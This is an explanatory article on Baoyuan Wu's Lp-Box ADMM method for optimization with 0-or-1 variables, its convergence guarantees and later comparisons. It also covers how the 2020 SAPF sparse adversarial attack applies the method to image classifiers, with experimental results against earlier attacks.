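# Baoyuan Wu's sparse adversarial attacks and the Lp-Box ADMM optimization method

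## What is a sparse adversarial attack, and why is it an integer programming problem?

Baoyuan Wu is a machine learning researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. He works on mathematical optimization and the security of neural networks, and two of his papers connect these subjects. *ℓp-Box ADMM* (Wu and Ghanem, 2016; journal version 2019) proposed a general method for optimization problems whose variables must each equal 0 or 1. The method uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a constrained problem into simple steps and performs them in turn. *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), 2020) adapted this method into an attack called SAPF, which aims to make image classifiers fail by changing only some of the values in an image.

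Wu received his doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2014 and then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Bernard Ghanem at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, where they wrote the optimization paper. From 2016 to 2020 he worked at Tencent AI Lab, the research arm of the Chinese internet company. The sparse attack paper, on which he and Yanbo Fan share first authorship, dates from the end of that period. He then moved to the university in Shenzhen, where he is now a tenured associate professor.

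### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it, although a person would still recognize the picture. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the model must classify a photograph of a spider monkey as a crane.

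Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights, and so can compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's scores change as each number in the image changes. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the output. The 2020 attack is targeted and white-box. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argue that the white-box assumption is realistic, because an attacker without this knowledge can train a substitute model and attack that, and the result often works on the original too.

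Their paper also gives the standard mathematical form of the problem. Let x be the image, with every value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the change, and let t be the target class. The attacker looks for the smallest δ for which the model assigns x + δ to class t and x + δ is still a valid image. The condition on the label is awkward to handle, since a label jumps from one class to another with nothing in between. Carlini and Wagner therefore swap it for a penalty:

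minimize ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here f is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, or zero if that difference is negative. The constant c sets how much weight f gets relative to the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds.

The meaning of "smallest" depends on how one measures δ. An entry here is one colour-channel value of one pixel, so a pixel in a red-green-blue image has three entries. The table compares two changes to a 32 × 32 pixel red-green-blue image, which has 3,072 entries.

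| Norm | What it measures | Two entries change, by 0.3 and −0.4 | Every entry changes by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 2 | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 30.72 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The two perturbations have nearly the same ℓ2 norm, but they differ widely in the other three norms, and which one is larger depends on the norm. The right-hand column is typical of a dense attack, which may alter every entry, and the column to its left is typical of a sparse attack, which alters only some. Published ℓ0 figures aren't always comparable, because papers count changes differently. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its channels change, while Fan and colleagues count entries, so changing all three channels of one pixel gives an ℓ0 norm of 3.

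Sparse changes can still be easy to see. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes dense and one-pixel attacks as two extremes that can both leave visible noise, because dense attacks change too many pixels and one-pixel attacks change a few too much. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) shows an image in which the attack altered only 0.04% of the pixels, yet every altered pixel stands out. Croce and Hein argue for studying such attacks partly because an ℓ0 attack tests how a model copes with dead pixels, a sticker on an object or dirt on a windshield. Fan and colleagues add that the positions an attack selects show which parts of an image the prediction depends on.

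### Where to change the image, and by how much

In a dense attack, the only unknown is how much to change each entry, while a sparse attack adds the question of which entries to change. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) stated the problem as a search for these two unknowns in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) still characterized every attack that limits the number of changed pixels as a local search over which pixels to change and what values to give them.

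Once the positions are fixed, finding the amounts is a familiar task. Each amount is a real number, the model's gradient shows which way to move it, and the methods built for dense attacks apply with little alteration. The positions are another matter, because an entry is either in the chosen set or out of it. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. The number of ways to choose 20 of them is

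3,072! / (20! · 3,052!) ≈ 2 × 10⁵¹

A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need around 7 × 10³⁴ years. The search would actually take longer, because testing a set fairly requires finding the best amounts for it. For an image of 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of the Inception-v3 network that several of these papers attack, the number of possible sets of 20 entries rises to about 1.5 × 10⁹⁰.

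A problem with many combinations can still be easy to solve. If each entry affected the model's answer independently of the others, the attacker could score each one alone, sort the scores and take the top 20. Croce and Hein use this kind of shortcut for a narrower task. They start with a dense change to an image and find the nearest valid image that differs from the original in at most k pixels. They compute a gain for each pixel and keep the k pixels with the largest gains. Sorting gives the exact answer because the squared distance between two images is a sum of separate terms, one per pixel.

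A neural network's output is not such a sum, because how much one entry matters depends on how the others have changed, and the best amount for an entry depends on where it sits. An experiment in *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) illustrates how closely position and amount can depend on each other. They optimized a patch of noise for one spot in one image until the network classified the image as the target class with at least 90% confidence. When they moved the patch by a single pixel, the network classified the image as its original class again, also with high confidence. They could train patches that still worked after being moved, but only by optimizing over many locations and images at once. An attacker who picks the positions first and the amounts afterwards may therefore choose positions that looked good only for amounts the attack will not use.

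*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) points out that a limit on the ℓ0 norm also makes the set of permitted changes non-convex. In a convex set, the average of any two members is also a member. The changes that a dense attack permits, such as all those in which no entry moves by more than 0.01, form a convex set. But if a sparse attack may change only one entry, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are permitted, while their average, (0.5, 0.5), is not, because it changes two entries. A search that stays inside the permitted set therefore cannot move straight from one to the other and has to return the first entry to zero before changing the second.

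### Variables that must be 0 or 1

Integer programming is optimization in which the variables must take whole values. Wu and Ghanem work with the form in which each variable is 0 or 1, and note that problems with more than two states per variable convert to this form with some extra variables. They write it as

minimize f(x), with x ∈ {0, 1}ⁿ and x ∈ C

where C stands for whatever further conditions the application imposes. Many tasks in computer vision fit this pattern, among them deciding whether each pixel belongs to an object or to the background. When some variables are restricted to 0 or 1 and others are continuous, the problem is a mixed integer program (MIP).

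A sparse attack can be written directly as a mixed integer program. Each entry has a 0-or-1 variable that indicates whether it changes and a real number for the size of the change, and exactly k of the 0-or-1 variables must equal 1. Fan and colleagues built SAPF on this formulation, and they call the 0-or-1 variables selection factors and the requirement on their sum a cardinality constraint.

The formulation is exact, but the problem is still hard to solve. Integer programming is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Some special forms can be solved exactly and quickly. Wu and Ghanem mention the Hungarian algorithm, which matches workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Such algorithms rely on a particular structure in the objective, and the loss of a deep network has no comparable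 structure.

Gradient descent, the usual method in white-box attacks, also can't act directly on a 0-or-1 variable. It repeatedly computes the slope and moves a small step downhill. A step from 0 to 0.03 leaves the permitted values, and rounding after each step returns the variable to 0, so the search makes no progress. The ℓ0 norm itself doesn't provide a useful slope either, because the count of changed entries stays the same when an entry's change grows from 0.30 to 0.31 and jumps by one when it grows from zero to a tiny amount. Carlini and Wagner abandoned plain gradient descent in their ℓ0 attack for this reason.

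The obvious workaround is relaxation, which means letting each variable take any value between 0 and 1, solving that easier problem, and rounding at the end. This works well for brightness changes, which are also whole numbers because digital images store each entry as one of 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner optimized over real numbers and rounded to the nearest level. When rounding weakened an attack, they could repair it with a greedy search over neighbouring levels, which never failed.

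Rounding to 0 or 1 is much coarser than rounding to one of 256 levels. Suppose the attacker may change 20 entries and the relaxed solution gives 40 entries a weight of 0.5 each, which adds up to the required 20. Rounding up changes all 40 entries, rounding down changes none, and applying 20 of the 40 at full strength produces a perturbation that the optimizer never evaluated. Wu and Ghanem object more generally that the rounded answer may violate the constraints and, because rounding comes after the optimization, isn't guaranteed to be even locally optimal. Exact methods such as branch-and-bound avoid this by solving relaxed problems repeatedly, which takes too long for many larger problems. Wu and Ghanem's own method keeps the variables continuous but replaces the 0-or-1 condition with the requirement that the solution lie both in a box and on a sphere, which meet only at 0-or-1 points.

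### How earlier attacks chose positions

Before 2020, attackers chose which positions to perturb in several ways, which Fan and colleagues sort into manual, heuristic and optimized methods. Fan and Wu had to measure their attack against these methods, which newer ones have since replaced. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, for example, starts from an ensemble of two versions of sparse projected gradient descent and a random search called Sparse-RS.

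In LaVAN, Karmon and colleagues chose by hand which pixels to change. They fixed a square of 42 × 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, and optimized only the values inside it. They put the square near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the main object. Their mask is also a list of zeros and ones, but they set it before the optimization starts.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the oldest of the heuristics, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA). JSMA uses the derivatives of the network's outputs to estimate how strongly each input value pushes the prediction towards the target class, changes the most promising values, and repeats. On handwritten digits it succeeded 97% of the time while altering 4.02% of the input values on average, or about 32 of an image's 784 pixels. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack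 (C&W-ℓ0) instead begins with every pixel available to change. It runs a dense ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixels that contribute least, and runs again on the rest until the attack no longer works. Carlini and Wagner call the remaining set minimal but possibly not minimum, because the elimination process may have missed a smaller one.

Croce and Hein's CornerSearch needs no gradients. For each pixel, it tries the eight extreme colours, such as pure red or white, which means 8,192 trial images for a CIFAR-10 image. It ranks these one-pixel changes by their effect, then combines several at random, favouring those near the top of the list. It draws a new combination each time, so a bad early choice doesn't restrict later ones, as it can in a greedy method. But the ranking scores each pixel alone, so pixels that work only in combination can rank too low to be drawn.

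Su and colleagues' One-Pixel attack searches over position and colour together. It keeps 400 candidates, each a set of coordinates with a colour, and improves them by differential evolution, which mixes existing candidates and keeps a new one only if it beats its parent. On the original CIFAR-10 test images, changing one pixel was enough to cause a misclassification for between 22.6% and 35.2% of images, depending on the network. A single pixel has only 1,024 possible positions, but the number of combinations grows rapidly when the attacker needs to change more pixels.

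ADMM had been used for adversarial attacks two years before Fan and Wu's. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, split the problem into one step that keeps the change small and another that enforces the target label, with extra variables that bring the two into agreement. In the ℓ0 version, the first step has a simple exact solution, which sets to zero every change whose square is below 2/ρ, where ρ is a penalty weight, and keeps the rest. Several of the same researchers then introduced StrAttack in *Structured Adversarial Attack*. It applies a similar cut-off to whole regions of the image, removing all the changes in a region if their combined size is too small, so the remaining changes gather in a few patches.

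Both attacks find the positions through optimization, using thresholds on the size of the change instead of 0-or-1 variables. The penalty weights therefore control the number of changed entries only indirectly. An attacker who wants to change exactly 20 entries has to adjust the weights and rerun the attack until it changes that many. Fan and colleagues criticized the ℓ0 version of Zhao and colleagues' framework for this lack of direct control.

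## How does Lp-Box ADMM solve problems with yes-or-no variables, and what does it guarantee?

An attacker who wants to change exactly 20 entries needs an optimizer that handles 0-or-1 variables directly. Wu and Ghanem built theirs on a geometric fact, which holds for any number of variables n and any positive p:

x ∈ {0, 1}ⁿ exactly when x ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ and ‖x − ½‖ₚᵖ = n/2ᵖ

The expression ‖x − ½‖ₚᵖ is the sum of |xᵢ − ½|ᵖ over all n variables. The first condition puts x in a box, and the second puts it on a sphere around the centre of the box. With two variables and p = 2, the box is a square and the sphere is the circle through its four corners, so the two shapes meet only at the corners.

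To prove this, first suppose that every xᵢ is 0 or 1. Then x lies in the box and every |xᵢ − ½| equals ½, so the n terms |xᵢ − ½|ᵖ add up to n/2ᵖ, which puts x on the sphere. Conversely, suppose that x lies in the box and on the sphere. The box keeps each |xᵢ − ½| at or below ½, so each term is at most 1/2ᵖ and reaches that value only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. Since the n terms add up to n/2ᵖ, each must equal 1/2ᵖ, so every xᵢ is 0 or 1.

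For p = 2, the sphere condition simplifies to Σ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = 0. This version is much older than Lp-Box ADMM. In *An Exact Penalty Method for Binary Optimization Based on MPEC Formulation* (2017), Yuan and Ghanem trace it to papers from 1969 and 1982. Wu and Ghanem extended it to other values of p and combined it with ADMM, although their experiments all use p = 2.

Linear relaxation, the usual first step before rounding, keeps the box but drops the sphere, so it allows every fractional point between the corners. In the clustering task described below, it gives every item a weight of 1/K in each of the K clusters, and no rounding rule can recover clusters from that. Penalty methods and Lp-Box ADMM both replace the 0-or-1 condition with an equivalent continuous one. Penalty methods add a term to f that favours 0-or-1 values, minimize the sum, increase the term's weight and repeat. Wu and Ghanem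 object that each round involves a difficult non-convex problem even if f is convex, and that the search can get stuck in poor local minima. Lp-Box ADMM leaves f unchanged and deals with the sphere in a separate step.

### The updates

Minimizing f over the corners is hard, but finding the nearest point in a box or on a sphere is easy. Wu and Ghanem therefore introduce two copies of x, called z₁ and z₂, and write the problem as

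minimize f(x), with x ∈ C, z₁ in the box, z₂ on the sphere, and x = z₁ = z₂

ADMM enforces the equalities gradually. The penalty weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ set the cost of a gap between x and each copy. The dual variables y₁ and y₂ accumulate these gaps from round to round and push x and the copies together. Each round has four steps:

1. **Update x.** Choose the x in C that minimizes f(x) + y₁ᵀ(x − z₁) + y₂ᵀ(x − z₂) + (ρ₁/2)‖x − z₁‖² + (ρ₂/2)‖x − z₂‖².
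2. **Project onto the box.** Compute x + y₁/ρ₁, raise any negative value to 0 and lower any value above 1 to 1. The result is the new z₁.
3. **Project onto the sphere.** Let a = x + y₂/ρ₂ − ½. For p = 2, the new z₂ is ½ + (√n/2) · a/‖a‖, which keeps the direction of a from the centre and sets its length to the radius.
4. **Update the dual variables.** Add γρ₁(x − z₁) to y₁ and γρ₂(x − z₂) to y₂, where γ is a step size between 0 and 1.

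Nearly all the computation is in the first step, whose difficulty depends on f and C. Wu and Ghanem concentrate on binary quadratic programs, in which f is quadratic and the constraints are linear. The first step then only requires solving one system of linear equations. They can also assume f is convex. Since xᵢ² = xᵢ when xᵢ is 0 or 1, adding a multiple of xᵢ² − xᵢ for each i doesn't change f at any corner, and a large enough multiple makes f convex.

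A small example shows one round. Let f(x) = (x₁ − 0.8)² + (x₂ − 0.3)², with no further constraints. The best 0-or-1 answer is (1, 0), where f is 0.13. Start at x = (0.8, 0.3), the minimum of f without the 0-or-1 condition, with both penalty weights at 1 and all dual variables at 0. This point is already in the box, so z₁ = (0.8, 0.3). For the sphere, a = (0.3, −0.2) has length 0.361 and the radius is √2/2 ≈ 0.707, so z₂ ≈ (1.088, 0.108), slightly outside the square. With the dual variables still at 0, the next x is

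x₁ = (2 · 0.8 + 0.8 + 1.088)/4 ≈ 0.872 and x₂ = (2 · 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.108)/4 ≈ 0.252

This point is closer to (1, 0) than the starting point was. The full algorithm updates the dual variables before it computes the next x, which moves x closer still. With γ = ½, the next x is about (0.908, 0.228). Rounding (0.8, 0.3) would have given the right answer immediately because the two variables in this example don't interact, but the method is meant for problems in which they do.

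### The 2016 experiments

Wu and Ghanem first tested the method on separating an object from its background in a photograph. A user marks a few pixels of each kind with brush strokes. The methods then label each pixel as object or background by minimizing an energy, which is higher when neighbouring pixels of similar colour receive different labels or when a pixel's label fits poorly with the strokes. With two labels, an algorithm called min-cut finds the exact minimum, so the other methods' results can be compared with a known optimum. Wu and Ghanem ran each method five times on several sizes of the same image. The table gives the average energies and CPU times for two of the sizes.

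| Method | Energy, 5,000 pixels | Time | Energy, 500,000 pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-cut (exact) | −1,371 | 0.007 s | −178,820 | 0.74 s |
| Lp-Box ADMM | −1,371 | 0.25 s | −178,029 | 29 s |
| Linear relaxation | −1,318 | 0.4 s | −172,446 | 127 s |
| Penalty method | −1,325 | 963 s | too slow to run | – |

On the larger image, Lp-Box ADMM came within 0.4% of the optimum, while linear relaxation missed it by 3.6%. Using a graphics processor reduced Lp-Box ADMM's running time to 7 seconds. Min-cut was still better and much faster, but its guarantee depends on the special form of this energy and does not hold with three or more labels.

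The second task was graph matching. Wu and Ghanem took pairs of frames from a 111-frame video of a house, with 30 landmarks per frame. They removed five landmarks at random from each frame and matched the rest one to one. Lp-Box ADMM scored slightly higher than factorized graph matching, a method designed for this problem, and took much less time. It beat the penalty method by 17% on average. Linear relaxation and one specialized method were faster. Standard branch-and-bound software did not produce comparable results within hours.

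In the third task, the methods divided data into clusters of equal size. On the letter data set, which has 20,000 items in 26 clusters, Lp-Box ADMM took 81 seconds. The penalty method took 20,523 seconds, or almost six hours, and reached a worse objective value. A third competitor, semidefinite relaxation, replaces the vector of variables with a much larger matrix, and it didn't finish on letter in reasonable time. On the wine data set, which has 178 items in three clusters, it reached the same objective value as Lp-Box ADMM, −3,533, but took 1,206 seconds instead of 0.84.

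The wine data also show that a better objective value doesn't always mean a better answer. The Rand Index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together. K-means, a simple clustering method that Wu and Ghanem used to initialize their own, scored 93.57% against the true classes, while Lp-Box ADMM scored 92.74%, even though k-means had the worse objective value (−3,504). On the other three data sets, Lp-Box ADMM had a higher Rand Index than k-means.

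### Two convergence results

The 2016 paper proves that, under two assumptions, the method converges to 0-or-1 values and its limit points are KKT points. The first assumption is that the penalty weights approach finite values, which the user can arrange. The second is that the dual variables stay bounded and their changes from round to round shrink to zero. Wu and Ghanem acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the second in all cases, though it held in all their experiments.

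The proof relies heavily on the second assumption, that the dual variables settle. This comes close to assuming that x ends up both in the box and on the sphere. The change in y₂ is γρ₂(x − z₂), so if the changes shrink to zero, the gap between x and its copy on the sphere must shrink too. The same is true of y₁ and the box. The proof also covers only binary quadratic programs with p = 2, so it does not apply to SAPF, which minimizes the non-quadratic loss of a neural network.

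In the journal version, *lp-Box ADMM*, Wu and Ghanem (2019) added a small perturbation of size ε to the problem and proved global convergence for the perturbed version. The solution is within O(ε) of a stationary and feasible point of the original problem, meaning that the distance is at most a constant times ε. Global convergence means that the iterations converge from any starting point, though not necessarily to the global optimum.

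*MAP Inference via ℓ2-Sphere Linear Program Reformulation* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2019) applies the same technique to MAP inference, the search for the most probable set of labels in a probabilistic model, such as the labels of all the pixels in an image. The standard linear relaxation of this problem can return fractional labels. Wu and colleagues added the sphere condition, which excludes all fractional solutions, and proved that a perturbed ADMM converges to an approximate KKT point. They also split the first step into many small problems that a computer can solve in parallel, whereas Lp-Box ADMM updates all the variables in a single step, which requires a lot of computation for large models.

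### What a KKT point guarantees

The KKT conditions extend the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum to problems with constraints. At a KKT point, the constraints exactly balance the downhill pull of f. A number called a multiplier measures how hard each constraint pushes. It can have either sign for an equation, such as the sphere condition, but cannot be negative for an inequality, such as xᵢ ≤ 1.

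For Lp-Box ADMM, these conditions turn out to exclude nothing. Take any 0-or-1 point x that satisfies the constraints and let s = 2x − 1, so that sᵢ is 1 where xᵢ is 1 and −1 where xᵢ is 0. Let v be the multiplier of the sphere and uᵢ the multiplier of the box face that xᵢ touches. Any further constraints in C can have multipliers of zero. For each variable, the balance condition is then

∂f/∂xᵢ + v·sᵢ + uᵢ·sᵢ = 0, which gives uᵢ = −sᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ − v

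The only remaining requirement is that no uᵢ is negative. Since v can have either sign, a sufficiently negative v always meets it. Every feasible 0-or-1 point is therefore a KKT point, however bad its objective value. In the example above, the worst corner is (0, 1), where f is 1.13. With v = −2, the box multipliers there are 0.4 and 0.6, and all the conditions hold. Geometrically, a corner has no other feasible points near it, so it is automatically a local minimum.

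Both convergence results are thus about feasibility. They show when the method ends at or near a 0-or-1 point that satisfies the constraints, which relaxation and rounding can't guarantee, but they don't show how good a solution that point is.

The penalty weight limits where the algorithm can stop. When the iterations settle at a corner, y₂ equals v·s, and the sphere projection returns that corner only if v is greater than −ρ₂/2. Without further constraints, the algorithm can therefore settle at a corner only if ρ₂ is more than twice the largest value of sᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ there. In the example, this threshold is 1.2 for (1, 0), 2.8 for (1, 1), and 3.2 for the other two corners. With ρ₂ fixed at 1, as in the worked step, the algorithm can't settle anywhere. With ρ₂ between 1.2 and 2.8, it can settle only at (1, 0), the best corner, and above 3.2 it can settle at any of the four. Raising the weight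 slowly is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee the best answer, because the threshold depends on the slope of f at a corner, not its value.

On his homepage, Wu writes that the method can solve "ANY" integer program "naturally and efficiently". The claim that it can solve any integer program is defensible if "solve" means finding a feasible 0-or-1 point, since the box and the sphere place no restriction on f. Whether the method is efficient depends on how hard the x update is for a particular f. The 2016 paper, however, states that the method does not guarantee a global solution.

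### Comparisons and later uses

The quality of the solutions therefore has to be tested by experiment. The most direct comparisons come from Ganzhao Yuan and Ghanem, who developed two rival methods for binary problems. These comparisons are not fully independent, because Ghanem also co-wrote the Lp-Box ADMM paper. In their 2017 paper, they call Lp-Box ADMM's convergence guarantee "weak". They prove a bound on the number of rounds their own penalty method needs, but that method also ends at a KKT point, and every feasible binary point satisfies the KKT conditions in their formulation too.

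In their 2017 experiments, Yuan and Ghanem looked for the most densely connected groups of nodes in eight large networks. Lp-Box ADMM beat linear relaxation in every case, but they judged its accuracy unsatisfying on four of the networks. Their own penalty method generally found denser groups in a similar time. On a network of about a million nodes, it took 621 seconds and Lp-Box ADMM took 554.

*Binary Optimization via Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints*, the longer version of this work by Yuan and Ghanem, reports objective values for more tasks. One task was to divide a set of points into two halves with the lowest possible objective value. Lp-Box ADMM reached 196.96, both of Yuan and Ghanem's methods reached 186.93, and linear relaxation reached 473.65. On five image segmentation problems, their penalty method did better than Lp-Box ADMM on two, equalled it on two and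 did worse on one. Their second method, a different form of ADMM, had the lowest value of the three on four of the problems and came close to the penalty method on the fifth.

These results may understate what Lp-Box ADMM can do, because Yuan and Ghanem raised its penalty weight tenfold every 20 iterations. Based on the thresholds derived above, such a rapid increase soon lets the algorithm settle at poor corners. Yuan and Ghanem tuned the starting weight but don't report trying a slower increase.

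Barkel and Sotirov, of Tilburg University, got good results by increasing the penalty weight much more slowly in *Improved semidefinite programming bounds for the maximum k-colorable subgraph problem* (May 2026). They multiplied the weight by 1.0001 in each iteration, so a tenfold increase took about 23,000 iterations. The problem is to colour as many nodes of a network as possible with k colours, so that no two connected nodes share a colour. It has applications such as assigning radio channels. Barkel and Sotirov extended the box and sphere from lists of 0-or-1 variables to matrices. They point out that their method might not converge to a feasible solution, let alone an optimal one.

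In a test by researchers who had no part in the original method, Lp-Box ADMM always found a feasible solution. On 30 benchmark problems, it improved on the best previously known solution in 20 cases, matched it in seven and fell short in three. On 38 others with known optima, it found an optimal solution in 35. The researchers didn't compare it with other general-purpose solvers for binary problems.

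Much of this success came from a step that Barkel and Sotirov added. Whenever the algorithm settles on a solution, they save it, halve the penalty weight and continue the search, until three attempts in a row bring no improvement. On a network of 1,085 nodes with five colours, the algorithm first settled on a solution that coloured 823 nodes. After repeated restarts it coloured 1,076. Both solutions satisfy the KKT conditions, but only the second is optimal. The restarts increased the running time from 190 to 3,011 seconds. A simple heuristic from earlier work also coloured 1,076 nodes, in six seconds.

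## How does the 2020 sparse attack choose what to change, and how well does it work?

SAPF applies Lp-Box ADMM to a harder objective than any in the tests above, the loss of a neural network. Fan and colleagues write the change to an image as a product of two lists, each with one value per entry:

change = δ ⊙ G

The list δ holds the magnitudes, G holds the 0-or-1 selection factors, and ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. With δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0.2) and G = (1, 0, 1), the attack changes the first entry by 0.3 and the third by 0.2 and leaves the second alone. The attacker then has to solve a mixed integer program:

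minimize ‖δ ⊙ G‖² + λ₁ · L(f(x + δ ⊙ G), t), with G ∈ {0, 1}ᴺ and ΣGᵢ = k

The first term is the squared ℓ2 norm of the change. L is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model f gives more probability to the target class t, and λ₁ sets the weight of this loss. N is the number of entries in the image. The attacker chooses k in advance, and SAPF searches for a change with a small ℓ2 norm that uses exactly k entries, rather than for the fewest entries that will fool the model.

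### The algorithm

Because δ and G multiply each other, SAPF optimizes them in turn. It starts with every selection factor at 1 and every magnitude at 0, and then repeats two stages up to ten times:

1. Hold G fixed and take 2,000 gradient steps on δ. This is almost the same task as a dense attack.
2. Hold δ fixed and apply Lp-Box ADMM to G. This means projecting two copies of G, called Y₁ and Y₂, onto the box and the sphere, moving G by gradient steps (again 2,000 per round), and updating the dual variables.

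In Wu and Ghanem's quadratic problems, the main update only required solving a system of linear equations. A network's loss can't be minimized exactly in this way, so SAPF updates G with gradient steps. It also handles the condition ΣGᵢ = k with a penalty weight ρ₃ and a separate dual variable, to which each update adds ρ₃(ΣGᵢ − k). The other two dual variables, Z₁ and Z₂, accumulate the gaps G − Y₁ and G − Y₂ as before, although these gaps are misprinted in the published formula as G − Z₁ and G − Z₂.

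If gᵢ is the slope of the loss at entry i, then by the chain rule the slope with respect to the magnitude δᵢ is Gᵢgᵢ, and the slope with respect to the selection factor Gᵢ is δᵢgᵢ. The gradient therefore can't adjust an entry's magnitude once its selection factor reaches zero, and it gives no information about whether to select an entry whose magnitude is zero. The attack avoids both problems at the start because its first stage is an ordinary dense attack, which gives the entries magnitudes before the second stage chooses among them. In later rounds, an entry whose factor has reached zero can come back only at its old magnitude.

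The penalty weights grow by 1% "after each iteration", which presumably means after each gradient step. If they grew only once per round, they would increase by about 10% over the ten rounds and never approach their stated maximum values. At 1% per step, a tenfold increase takes about 230 steps. This growth is slower than in the schedule Yuan and Ghanem used when they tested Lp-Box ADMM, and much faster than in Barkel and Sotirov's.

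An outer search for λ₁ tries up to six values between 0 and 100 and stops at the first one that produces a successful attack, so a different value might have given a smaller change. In the worst case, the whole procedure takes 6 × 10 × 4,000 = 240,000 gradient steps for one image and one target. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their inexact updates rule out a theoretical guarantee of convergence, but report that the algorithm always converged in their experiments.

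### Two variants

Separating positions from magnitudes lets an attacker put conditions on either one. The first variant, SAPF-GS, encourages the changes to cluster. It divides the image into regions, takes the ℓ2 norm of G in each region, and adds the sum of these norms to the objective. Four selected entries add √4 = 2 to this sum if they share a region, but 4 if each is in a different one. With 350 regions per image, the changes in Fan and colleagues' examples clustered around the main object but also became larger.

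The second variant, SAPF-VI, aims to make the changes harder to see. It multiplies each entry's change by a weight in the first term of the objective, which penalizes changes to heavily weighted entries more. People notice noise more easily on a smooth surface than on a textured one, so one version uses high weights where neighbouring pixels have similar values. In a photograph of a conch, this moved the largest changes from the plain background to the shell. Fan and colleagues judged both variants by looking at example images and did not test whether viewers noticed the changes less.

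### The 2020 experiments

The main experiments used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each image had nine target classes, giving 9,000 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 900 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 model was a small convolutional network with 79.51% accuracy, and the ImageNet model was Inception-v3. The table gives averages over all targets, with running times from Fan and colleagues' supplement.

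| Attack | CIFAR-10: ASR | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | Seconds per image | ImageNet: ASR | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Pixel | 5.5% | 3 | 1.286 | 3.33 | 0% | 3 | 1.179 | 217 |
| CornerSearch | 59.3% | 549 | 3.481 | 1.23 | 1.3% | 58,792 | 28.29 | 464 |
| PGD ℓ0+ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 555 | 1.169 | 0.19 | 95.6% | 56,919 | 4.508 | 1.46 |
| SparseFool | 99.9% | 553 | 1.041 | 0.54 | 80.6% | 59,940 | 1.219 | 16.6 |
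| C&W-ℓ0 | 100% | 603 | 0.805 | 11.3 | 100% | 70,885 | 1.117 | 319 |
| StrAttack | 100% | 543 | 0.524 | 79.7 | 100% | 58,581 | 0.974 | 1,443 |
| SAPF | 100% | 539 | 0.435 | 63.2 | 100% | 56,218 | 0.719 | 1,139 |

PGD ℓ0+ℓ∞, Croce and Hein's white-box attack, takes gradient steps while limiting both the number of changes and the size of each. SparseFool replaces the ℓ0 norm with the ℓ1 norm, which is easier to optimize. Its designers intended it for untargeted attacks, so a targeted test may put it at a disadvantage.

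SAPF, StrAttack and C&W-ℓ0 always succeeded, and SAPF's perturbations had the lowest ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10, their norm was 17% below StrAttack's and 46% below C&W-ℓ0's. On the hardest of the nine targets, the norm was 0.604 for SAPF, 0.771 for StrAttack and 1.141 for C&W-ℓ0.

SAPF's low ℓ0 norm, which Fan and colleagues also count as a success, mostly reflects how they set up the comparison. They ran C&W-ℓ0 first and used its average ℓ0 norm as a reference for choosing k in the other attacks. As a result, SAPF changed about 18% of all entries on CIFAR-10 and 21% on ImageNet. That is sparse only in a loose sense, and the table doesn't show which method is best when the attacker may change very few entries.

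In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues ran SAPF with much smaller budgets. They lowered k to 20 on CIFAR-10 (0.65% of the entries) and 100 on ImageNet (0.04%), and allowed larger changes until the attack succeeded. As k fell, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms rose and the ℓ1 norm fell, because the attack made fewer but larger changes. They did not run the competing attacks at these budgets.

The supplement includes a test against adversarial training, a defence in which the model learns from attacked images. Fan and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network against dense attacks that changed each entry by at most 8/255. SAPF still succeeded on all 752 images that the network classified correctly, although its average ℓ2 norm rose from 0.435 to 2.033. C&W-ℓ0 also succeeded every time, but with an average ℓ2 norm of 4.748. StrAttack's success rate dropped to 51.73%.

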